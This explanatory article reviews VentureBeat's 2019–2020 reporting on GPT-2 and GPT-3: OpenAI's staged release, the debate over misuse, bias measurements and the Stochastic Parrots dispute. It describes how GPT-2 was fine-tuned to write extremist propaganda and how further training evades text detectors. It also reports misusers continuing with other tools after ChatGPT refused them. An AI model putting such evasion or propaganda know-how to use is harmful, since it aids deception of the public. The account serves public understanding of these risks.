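# Khari Johnson's VentureBeat coverage of GPT-2, GPT-3 and the risks of large language models

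## Khari Johnson, VentureBeat and the language models of 2019 and 2020

Khari Johnson is an American technology reporter. He joined VentureBeat, a US technology news site, in 2016 and was covering artificial intelligence there when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both are language models, programs that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, which also enables them to write text. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse, and it never let the public download GPT-3. VentureBeat reported on both decisions as they happened, as well as on early research into bias in such models and the argument over how large they should become.

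### The reporter and the newsletter

Johnson covered local news before AI. Between 2010 and 2014 he was an editor at Patch, AOL's network of community news sites, where he covered Imperial Beach, California, and wrote a column that explained city council agendas in plain English before the meetings. This account comes from the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab's *Khari Johnson*, a biography at the University of Virginia, where he was a fellow in 2024–25. VentureBeat then made him the first hire for its AI Channel, a small reporting team. He started in June 2016, according to Talking Biz News' *Wired hires Johnson to cover artificial intelligence*, and covered ethics and policy as well as technical advances in language processing and computer vision. In early 2019 he signed himself "AI Staff Writer", and TWIML's *Khari Johnson*, a short profile from later in his VentureBeat years, lists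 him as senior AI staff writer.

His first stories were largely about consumer products. Fortune's *Khari Johnson*, an index of his VentureBeat pieces that the magazine also ran, lists articles from early 2017 on making Amazon's Alexa sound less robotic and on planning a night out entirely through iMessage. According to CalMatters' *Khari Johnson*, his current biography, products and profit drove his approach at first, until human rights abuses and "extreme power imbalances" turned him toward the effects of technology on the public. The change was probably less clear-cut, since one of the January 2017 pieces was already about a $27 million fund for AI ethics. He wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 stories midway through this change.

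Johnson left VentureBeat to become a senior staff writer at WIRED. He then moved to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California and includes the technology publication The Markup, where he is the first technology reporter. He writes mostly about state politics there. *Khari Johnson*, an index of his CalMatters stories on the local site Stocktonia, runs from the governor's veto of an AI bill in September 2024 to a March 2026 piece on what immigration authorities get from California's "fusion centers".

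At VentureBeat, Johnson also wrote AI Weekly, a newsletter that mixed news with his own judgement. The issue of 22 February 2019, sent out the week after GPT-2's debut, opens with an essay on the dispute over OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Johnson quotes OpenAI's researchers and their critics before giving his own view. He found it "an encouraging trend" that creators should bear some responsibility for what they create, but he also thought that limiting access might damage the science if it became a habit. The essay is followed by links to the week's VentureBeat stories, including one on smart-speaker shipments, then a video of a panel discussion about GPT-2 and a few articles from other outlets, including one on a prize for AI ethics from Pope Francis and Microsoft. Johnson's August 2019 news report on GPT-2 does not include a similar verdict.

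### The articles and their bylines

These are VentureBeat's main pieces on large language models from the period.

- 22 February 2019: the AI Weekly issue on the GPT-2 dispute. Byline: Johnson.
- August 2019: VentureBeat's *Nvidia trains world's largest Transformer-based language model*, on the chipmaker's Megatron. Byline unconfirmed.
- 20 August 2019: VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, on the third of GPT-2's four sizes. Byline: Johnson.
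- February 2020: VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model*, on Turing-NLG. Byline unconfirmed.
- Late May 2020: VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts gigantic GPT-3 language model with 175 billion parameters*, on the GPT-3 paper and its first figures on bias. Byline unconfirmed.
- 11 June 2020: VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, on the service that sold access to GPT-3. Byline unconfirmed.
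- 3 December 2020: VentureBeat's *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality* (2020), on the researcher Timnit Gebru. Byline unconfirmed.
- February 2021: a report on a workshop that OpenAI and Stanford researchers held about GPT-3, which IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, cites. Byline unconfirmed.
- April 2021: VentureBeat's *Researchers detail systemic issues and risk to society in language models*, on a paper about language agents from Google's DeepMind. Byline unconfirmed.

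Johnson shared the beat with Kyle Wiggers, the other reporter listed in the newsletter as a contact for news tips, so a piece without a confirmed byline may well be someone else's work.

Two of the unconfirmed pieces contain wrong dates. In late May 2020 VentureBeat wrote that Microsoft had introduced its 17-billion-parameter model "earlier this month", but Microsoft had introduced it on 10 February, as BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) reported two days later. In June VentureBeat dated the release of the full GPT-2 to December 2019 instead of 5 November. Neither error affects the articles' arguments, but the companies are a better source of dates for a timeline.

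### How a language model works

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), writing that it had trained the model "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), likens GPT-3's training task to the autocomplete feature on a phone.

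Take the words "The reporter filed the". A language model turns them into a list of possible next words with a probability for each. With invented numbers, the list might be "story" at 0.55, "report" at 0.20, "lawsuit" at 0.10 and every other word together at 0.15. To write, the program draws a word according to those odds. Suppose it draws "story". It adds the word to the text and repeats the whole calculation on "The reporter filed the story", this time perhaps giving "late" a probability of 0.30. The chance of the continuation "story late" is then 0.55 × 0.30, or 0.165. Long passages come out of the same loop. (Real models work with word fragments as well as whole words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000 in GPT-2's case.)

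Training runs the same calculation on text that people have already written, where the next word is known. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word was "story", the penalty is −ln 0.55, about 0.6. If it was "lawsuit", the penalty is −ln 0.10, about 2.3. In that case, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "lawsuit" a little more likely in that position, and it repeats this process over billions of words.

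Developers compare models by their average penalty on text kept out of training. They usually report this as perplexity, which is *e* raised to that average, and lower is better. For the two words "story late" the perplexity is about 2.5, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.5 equally likely words. Microsoft used a chart of perplexity to compare its own model with Nvidia's.

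GPT-2, GPT-3 and the other models in VentureBeat's headlines are all Transformers, a design from 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the model give different weight to different earlier words. If "reporter" in the example were changed to "lawyer", "lawsuit" should rank much higher on the list, because that word matters more than "the" or "filed". Some earlier designs had to compress the whole context into a single representation of fixed length. Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's language research, called that "a very difficult task" in a phone briefing for VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model*.

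A language model learns which words tend to follow which, but it is not trained to check whether a sentence is true or fair. It can produce a convincing false news story as readily as a true one, which raises worries about misuse. It also picks up whatever its training text habitually says about groups of people, leading to worries about bias.

Johnson imprecisely called GPT-2 "a conversational AI system" in February 2019 and a conversational model in August, although OpenAI had trained it to continue any kind of text and had not built it for dialogue. By February 2020, VentureBeat described such models more accurately, saying they "predict the word that comes next".

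### Parameters, weights and size

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. The file that holds them after training is called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can change it by training it further. A model has open weights if anyone may download them.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Size relative to full GPT-2 |
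|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large version) | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | 0.2 |
| GPT-2, smallest | OpenAI | released February 2019 | 124 million | 0.08 |
| GPT-2, second | OpenAI | released May 2019 | 355 million | 0.2 |
| GPT-2, third | OpenAI | released August 2019 | 774 million | 0.5 |
| GPT-2, full | OpenAI | released November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| Megatron | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 |
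| Turing-NLG (T-NLG) | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 11 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 117 |

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 listed slightly different sizes, from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters, but the company later corrected its count. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* gives the newer figures, with 1,558 million for the full model. Unlike the other models in the table, BERT was trained to fill in missing words in a passage, which makes Google's model well suited to analysing text but poor at generating it.

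In August 2019, NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* presented the company's model as the largest of its type. Six months later, Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* announced one twice as big and explained that larger models lead to better results. GPT-3 was ten times bigger than Microsoft's model. Participants in the OpenAI and Stanford workshop found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came from scale alone, and one said the steady improvement "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

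GPT-3 had more training text than GPT-2 as well as more parameters. The same paper lists 570 gigabytes of text for GPT-3, about fourteen times GPT-2's 40, so a comparison of the two models cannot by itself separate the effect of size from the effect of more text. In May 2020 VentureBeat greatly overstated the amount of training text, writing that GPT-3 had trained on "nearly a trillion words" from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That number describes the archive before OpenAI filtered it. VentureBeat's article on GPT-2 had equated 40 gigabytes with about 10 billion words, and at that rate 570 gigabytes is just over 140 billion words.

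A model's size also determines who can run it. At four bytes per parameter, the full GPT-2 takes up about 6 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. GPT-3 needs about 350 gigabytes even at two bytes per parameter, far more than any single graphics processor of 2020 could hold. Nvidia's engineers had already met this problem with Megatron and solved it by splitting each copy of the model across eight processors. They trained 64 copies in parallel, using 512 processors in all. A university group or a small company could work with GPT-2 once it had the file, but to work with GPT-3 it would also have needed hardware that could hold the model.

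### Few-shot learning and API access

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which meant changing its weights through further training on a data set for that job, often thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues tested whether a large enough model could do without this step. In few-shot learning, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model is to continue, and the weights don't change. For example, the most likely next word after the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:" is "lait". One-shot learning uses a single example, and zero-shot learning uses only a description of the task.

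VentureBeat reported from the paper that GPT-3 did well at arithmetic and at using invented words in sentences. It also came close to the best existing systems on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but did badly on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and on middle school and high school exam questions. Even so, few-shot learning reduced the skill needed to put the model to a new use. Someone with no training in machine learning could have it translate a menu or write phishing emails by typing a few lines.

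OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and described the service as "text in, text out" (OpenAI, 2020). A customer's software sends a prompt over the internet, the model runs on OpenAI's computers, and the continuation comes back. Because the weights stay with OpenAI, it can monitor what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. A developer can't do this once it has released a model's weights. OpenAI put the full GPT-2 model's weights online in November 2019 (*GPT-2 1.5B release*) and cannot recall the copies that people made.

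## The staged release of GPT-2 and the dispute over misuse

### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a blog post and a technical paper. It published the smallest of the four versions, about 8% the size of the full model, with code for generating text. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training code and the training text, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI listed four such applications: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People were already doing all four before GPT-2, but OpenAI worried that language models would make them cheaper.

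On topics that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, the model produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A propagandist could still use the model, because discarding bad passages takes less work than writing good ones. OpenAI also described how further training on Amazon reviews would let the model write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

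OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure" its decision to withhold the larger versions was right, and that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It expected only to limit how many organisations did so at first, giving the field time to discuss publication rules like those long debated in biotechnology and cybersecurity. OpenAI promised to discuss its decision publicly again in six months, but did not promise to release the larger versions.

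### Johnson's newsletter of 22 February

Johnson's VentureBeat newsletter, published eight days later, reports that François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision irresponsible fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Outsiders can hardly test that charge, because it concerns OpenAI's motives. OpenAI did get publicity, and it had let some reporters try the model. But a company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to describe the model's failures or admit that others could copy it.

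OpenAI research scientists Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage defended the decision in a live discussion hosted by the podcast *This Week in Machine Learning & AI*. They said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. By this reasoning, OpenAI has to justify releasing a model, not withholding it. That makes sense if releasing a model by mistake is worse than withholding one by mistake, since OpenAI could publish a withheld model later but could not take back a published one. Askell and Brundage also said OpenAI had considered giving vetted researchers or companies access.

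Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, thought the policy counterproductive. She argued that it hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to resources, and did little to stop malicious people from building their own copy from ideas that were already public. These claims are in slight tension, because if anyone can copy the model, researchers lose little when OpenAI withholds it, and if copying is hard, withholding it does slow attackers down. Both claims hold only where the attackers have more money and skill than the students. That is true of a state propaganda agency but not of a small-time spammer, whose money and skill are similar to a student's.

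Johnson also reports two other views. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had told VentureBeat the year before that thinking about the risks of AI is "safety engineering" and not fear-mongering. He compared AI to fire, saying that nobody is for or against fire but everyone is against arson. The comparison answers the complaint that caution means hostility to technology, but it doesn't help decide whether to publish a particular model. Tegmark was also speaking before GPT-2 existed.

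Researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM had recently created the Responsible AI Licenses, which offered an option between publishing a model and withholding it. The licences let developers share a model but forbid certain uses, making violations a legal matter. Danish Contractor, one of the founders, told VentureBeat that the group had started by considering the risks its own work could pose. Such a licence probably restrains companies, which can be sued, more than anonymous fraudsters, who were a large part of OpenAI's worry.

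Johnson agreed partly with both sides, supporting responsible creators but opposing a habit of closed access. He added that it was hard to say whether restrictions would stop determined, well-funded attackers from copying a model.

The newsletter's headline, "Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society and science", does not match its text. Nobody in the newsletter calls the model a threat to science. Anandkumar and Johnson thought that withholding it was the danger to science. Only OpenAI's staff came close to calling the model a danger to society, and they said they were uncertain. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought the critics supported OpenAI's decision. Editors often write headlines, so the mistake may not be Johnson's.

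The newsletter also overstates how well the model did on tests. Johnson wrote that GPT-2 had the best results in seven of eight benchmarks of language *understanding*, "for things like reading comprehension and answering questions". The seven records reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) were on language *modelling* data sets, which mostly measure how well a model predicts text. On one of them, Penn Treebank, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 46.5 to 35.8. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where it scored 42.2 against a record of 21.8, probably in part because that data set shuffles its sentences, which removes the longer context that GPT-2 was good at using.

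On a separate test of reading comprehension, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the 127,000 training examples available for the task. That was impressive but not a record, and OpenAI's own post described the scores on question answering and similar tasks as "far from state-of-the-art". The slip made GPT-2 look better at understanding text than it was. It matters less for the dispute over misuse, since a program can write fluent fake news or spam without being able to pass a comprehension test.

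### The releases of May and August

In May 2019 OpenAI published the second version, with 355 million parameters, and called its policy "staged release". The company would publish larger and larger versions and look for harm between releases. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which seems right. In August, OpenAI's researchers explained that they had "decided not to release all four GPT-2 models simultaneously", as if they had planned the schedule from the start, but the February post contains none.

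For its May decision, OpenAI considered factors including how easily different users could get coherent text from each version, how much human work that took, and how soon others would publish a copy. It judged that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, and it gave the two larger versions only to partners working on AI and security. It also published about 250,000 text samples for each model and sampling setting it tested, so that outside researchers who lacked the larger models could study how to detect machine-written text.

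OpenAI released the third version, with 774 million parameters, on 20 August. It also published a template contract for organisations that wanted to share unreleased models, and a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which it revised in November. Four institutions were now studying the larger versions. Cornell University tested how easily people believed the generated text, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting it. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

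OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back the large versions of Grover, their generator of news articles, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible". A single group could still end that coordination by publishing its model.

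Johnson's VentureBeat article of the same day briefly summarizes the report and the blog post, including the contract, the four partners and the beneficial uses that OpenAI hoped for, such as code completion and better chatbots. It also adds commercial background that was not in the February newsletter. OpenAI had changed its nonprofit status in March and had since raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Johnson mentions this alongside the earlier accusation of a publicity stunt, without drawing a conclusion.

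Johnson's article wrongly said that the two earlier versions had gone to "select researchers". Anyone could download them, and only the unpublished larger versions were restricted to partners. He also wrote that early critics had seen the failure to release the source code as a potential threat to society and to scientists. The February headline had used nearly the same wording about the model itself, and the new version describes the critics' position much better.

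Johnson reported Cornell research in which more than 70% of readers found GPT-2's text credible as a New York Times article. OpenAI gave the figure as 72% in one group of readers, compared with 83% for real Times articles, so about one reader in six did not find even the real articles credible. The researchers also had a person select some of the generated samples before readers saw them, to imitate a disinformation team that uses a program and picks its best output. The 72% therefore applies to GPT-2's text after human selection, which Johnson's readers had no way to know.

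### The OpenGPT-2 copy

The restraint among developers ended two days later, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size that OpenAI was still withholding. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling. They adapted the published code of Grover and rebuilt the training text as OpenAI had built it, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Their model's perplexity was similar to the original's on most data sets. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated.

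Anandkumar had predicted something like this, and the copy supports both halves of her argument. Two students could rebuild the model from public ideas, so a well-funded attacker could have done it too. But they needed a sponsor to donate $50,000 of computing, and a student without one would still have had to wait for OpenAI. The copy also shows that withholding had some effect, since nobody could download a full-size model of this kind for about six months after the announcement.

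Such a delay is less useful as computing gets cheaper. Willison (2026), on his programming blog, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who estimated in January 2026 that he could train a model to GPT-2's level in about three hours for $73. Karpathy put the original cost at about $43,000, a drop of roughly 600-fold in seven years.

The students' second reason for publishing was defence. Large language models were the best available tools for recognising text written by such models, so Cohen thought OpenAI was delaying countermeasures more than it was delaying copies. OpenAI's sample collection weakens this argument, since researchers could train a detector on the samples alone, but does not refute it. An attacker can make a model's output harder to detect by training it further on text they choose, and defenders also need the weights to study this properly.

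Other researchers MIT Technology Review interviewed that month were more interested in the precedent than in GPT-2 itself. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might serve as an example for later projects. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was generating some.

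### The final release and the partner studies

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019. Its main evidence-based argument was that the last increase in size added little danger. The Cornell researchers had asked about 200 people per model to rate the credibility of its text on a ten-point scale. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI called the last difference marginal and wrote that it made the company more inclined to release the full model.

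The sample size supports that reading. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would be 2 × √(2/200), or 0.2 points. The 0.19-point gap between the two largest models would be about one standard error and could easily be chance, while the 0.65-point gap between the second and third versions would be more than three standard errors.

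The bigger jump in credibility had already come with OpenAI's August release. This is a weakness of staged release. Developers compare the next model with the one already public, so small steps can add up to a large one without any single step looking serious. In August the Cornell findings had made OpenAI "more cautious", but by November a comparison from the same partners counted in favour of release.

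The Middlebury researchers asked instead what an extremist group could do with the weights. They trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each. The experiment showed that this misuse was technically possible, but it could not show that any group wanted to do it or that the output would win over more people than human-written propaganda.

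Detection was the weakest part of the defence. OpenAI built a detector by training RoBERTa, another language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, and it caught about 95% of the generated text. But machine-written text may be rare in what a platform has to check, in which case most of the posts flagged could be human-written. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, it catches 95 of the 100 but flags 495 human-written posts, so about five out of six flags are wrong. With error rates of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 machine-written posts and 10 human-written ones. This is why OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

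Text from larger models was harder to detect, and further training made detection harder still. At Middlebury, detectors did poorly on the extremist text, although their results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as which account posted a text and when. It also released its own detector, while acknowledging that attackers could use it to practise evasion.

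### "No strong evidence of misuse"

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no malicious code, instructions or actual cases. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, people who discussed misuse on public forums showed little technical understanding of machine learning, and these discussions had declined by the May release.

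This is decent evidence that no visible wave of abuse followed the smaller releases, and it counts against the more alarming predictions of February. It is weak evidence about hidden use, because anyone who downloads a model can run it privately, and OpenAI's own detection results implied that nobody could reliably identify the model's output in ordinary web traffic. OpenAI acknowledged that state agencies are harder to monitor than amateurs on a forum. The finding also could not cover the full model, which had only just become public, and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for only eleven weeks.

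It also does not settle who was right in February. One would expect little misuse either if GPT-2 was never dangerous or if the delay made the people most tempted to misuse it lose interest. The second explanation has some support, because the amateurs on the forums were the people least able to train a copy themselves. But OpenAI had no comparison case in which it published everything at once, and the lack of reported abuse after November makes the first explanation more likely for a model as unreliable as GPT-2.

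### Misuse since 2019

In *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark (2024), who by then worked at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, looked back on a time when "wild-eyed technologists" had made very confident claims about the future. Willison (2024), in a post with the same title, quotes the main lesson that well-founded forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but forecasters are poor at judging when, on what scale and how severely. Clark saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now.

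The misuses listed in 2019 did occur, with much stronger models. OpenAI can see some of them because its models now run on its own servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five secret propaganda campaigns that the company had stopped in three months, none of which seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience through its services. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) that the hardest part of such a campaign is still getting the material to spread, whereas the 2019 debate had been mostly about the cost of writing it.

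A year later the company reported more cases and a wider range of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains ten case studies. Five cover influence operations, and a sixth combines an influence operation with social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Two cover hacking, one covers a scheme to get IT jobs by deception, and one covers a scam. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025) notes that many of the campaigns had links to China, Russia or Iran.

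These figures count only the operations that OpenAI found and chose to describe, so they do not measure how common misuse is. An increase could come from better detection or from more abuse. The figures also exclude people who run open-weight models on their own computers, which is the kind of use that the GPT-2 debate was about.

Fraud may be the more serious of the two problems, because a scam can make money from a handful of victims without reaching a large audience. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, on a February 2026 threat report, describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that used ChatGPT and targeted young men in Indonesia. The same report covers accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose users planned influence campaigns and drafted forged documents. ChatGPT refused some of their requests, but related efforts continued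 with other tools.

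## Bias in GPT-3 and the case against ever larger models

The argument over GPT-2 was mostly about deliberate misuse. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, its researchers also measured the bias in the model's output when no one was trying to misuse it. VentureBeat reported two of these measurements, on race and on occupations, and noted that many other language models came without such an assessment. Within a year, critics were asking whether anyone should build models this large.

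### The bias tests in the GPT-3 paper

For the race test, Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The Asian man was very" and "People would describe the Black person as", and generated 800 continuations of each. They took the words that appeared disproportionately often with each race and looked them up in SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. On their scale, "amicable" gets 87.5, "sloping" gets 0 and "horrid" gets −87.5. A race whose texts contain more words like "horrid" gets a lower score.

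VentureBeat reported that "Asian" had the highest score in three of the seven model sizes tested and that "Black" had low scores in five. This is accurate but slightly understated, since "Black" ranked lowest in those five. The article also left out the paper's warnings. The dictionary scores words without regard to context, so a passage condemning slavery can lower the score of the people it is about. The prompts themselves mentioned race, so the test cannot show how often race affects the model's ordinary output. Because all seven models learned from the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies would be.

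The occupation test is more direct because it uses the model's own probabilities. The researchers entered "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of words like "man" and words like "woman" coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. VentureBeat wrote only that GPT-3 was most likely to suggest a male identifier. Male words were more likely for bankers, legislators and masons, and female words for nurses, midwives and receptionists.

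Much of that pattern could reflect who does which job, but employment statistics can't easily explain why adding "competent" to the prompt increased the bias toward male words, a result that VentureBeat omitted. OpenAI took the logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability for each occupation and averaged it over all of them. The average was −1.11 for the plain prompt, −2.14 for prompts such as "The competent detective was a", and −1.15 with "incompetent" instead. If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about 3 times as likely as female ones after the plain prompt and 8.5 times as likely after the "competent" version.

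Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020) found preliminary hope in the paper that larger models would be less biased, but the support for this was thin. Differences between races narrowed only "marginally" in the larger models. The paper also tested whether models could tell who a pronoun referred to, such as whether "she" meant the advisor or the advisee. When the right answer was the occupation, the full GPT-3 was the only size that did better with female pronouns (81.7% correct) than with male ones (76.7%).

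The paper's figures also give a better estimate of GPT-3's training text than VentureBeat's "nearly a trillion words". They are in tokens, which are words or word fragments. OpenAI had 499 billion tokens after filtering and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, or about 225 billion words at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. (The size of the text files suggests fewer words, but that figure probably refers to compressed text.) Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) reported "half a trillion words", apparently mistaking the 499 billion tokens for words.

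### Anti-Muslim bias and its replications

In a test on religion that VentureBeat did not mention, the GPT-3 paper also found that the words "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) examined this more closely in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They entered "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent, compared with about 15% for Christians. GPT-3 also completed an analogy about the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

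Their definition of violence was crude. A completion counted as violent if it contained any keyword from a list that included "ax" and "shot", even as part of another word, so the word "taxi" or a mention of a shot of vodka would count. But such errors should affect all religions about equally and are very unlikely to produce a gap of 50 percentage points.

Abid and colleagues also tried putting a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 adjectives, this reduced violent completions from 66% to 46%, and the six best adjectives reduced them to 20%. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked better because it changed the subject, often to money. One of the resulting stories was still about a bank robbery. The compliments shifted the topic without removing the model's association between Muslims and violence.

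OpenAI then used people's ratings of GPT-3's output to retrain it as InstructGPT. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the experiment on InstructGPT with 600 prompts about Muslims, Christians and Hindus. Only five completions showed the person in the prompt committing a violent crime, but all five were about Muslims. If the researchers divided the prompts evenly among the three religions, that is 2.5% of the prompts about Muslims.

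The fall from 66% is partly due to a stricter count. Hemmatian and Varshney read the violent completions themselves and found that the person in the prompt was not the attacker in 27% of them, and that it was unclear whether the act was a crime in 16%. But removing 43% of the 66 violent completions in the original study would still leave about 38, so retraining had also made a large difference.

Retraining made less difference when the prompt contained a name. Hemmatian and Varshney replaced "a Muslim" with invented names such as "Ayman Elamin" and ran 480 prompts. Muslim names led to 18 violent completions, Christian names to eight and Hindu names to four. Across all their experiments, bombs and terrorism came up only in the violent stories about Muslims, while armed robbery was spread about evenly among the groups. They suggest that retraining had concentrated on explicit links between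 a group and a stereotype, and so left indirect ones in place.

The improvement did not last either. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) ran the test on ChatGPT. When the prompt mentioned religion, they found much more bias than in InstructGPT, though less than in the original GPT-3. When the prompt used names instead, the rate of violence was about the same as before. Their abstract says the bias was many times stronger "regardless of prompt format", which goes further than their results. Developers evidently have to measure bias again after each round of training, because an earlier fix may not survive.

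### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

On 3 December 2020 VentureBeat described a draft paper it had obtained, which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Timnit Gebru had just lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over the paper. Google said she had resigned, which she denied. By 15 December, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest. The paper reviewed existing research and reported no new experiments, and it was famous three months before publication largely because of the dispute and the protest.

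The draft's argument about data starts from the fact that nobody knew what was in the training text. Reading GPT-3's 225 billion words at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take about 1,700 years. If developers don't document their data, the draft argued, nobody can trace a harmful output to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. But people may still be able to check a data set that large by reading samples. In April 2021, VentureBeat reported that more than 50 volunteers had audited data sets for machine translation. They rated samples from 205 languages and found that less than half the data was usable in 87 of them. Looking at 100 sentences often revealed serious problems, even to people who did not speak the language well. The audit supports the demand for documentation but weakens the claim that size makes it impossible.

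The draft also warned that models absorb a "hegemonic world view" from this text, meaning the outlook of the groups that dominate society. More text does not necessarily add more points of view. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text by its similarity to GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. These figures are only indirect evidence, since they describe the people who shared the links, not those who wrote the pages. Filtering out offensive language can narrow the range of views further. The builders of another large data set removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so also removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

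The published paper cites an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Unlike most projects, that one searched automatically through many possible designs. An ordinary training run of Google's BERT produced 1,438 pounds, or about 0.65 tonnes, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, so the larger figure is more than 400 times as high. GPT-3 needed far more computing than its predecessor, thousands of units compared with tens for the full GPT-2. OpenAI answered that a trained model uses little energy to run, about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages of text. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many pages people ask for, and Bender and colleagues point out that running a model can use more energy than training it.

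They also object on grounds of fairness. Climate change harms poorer communities most, such as those in Sudan and the Maldives, while large models mainly serve speakers of English and a few other languages. The financial cost of these models also keeps researchers without rich employers out of the field.

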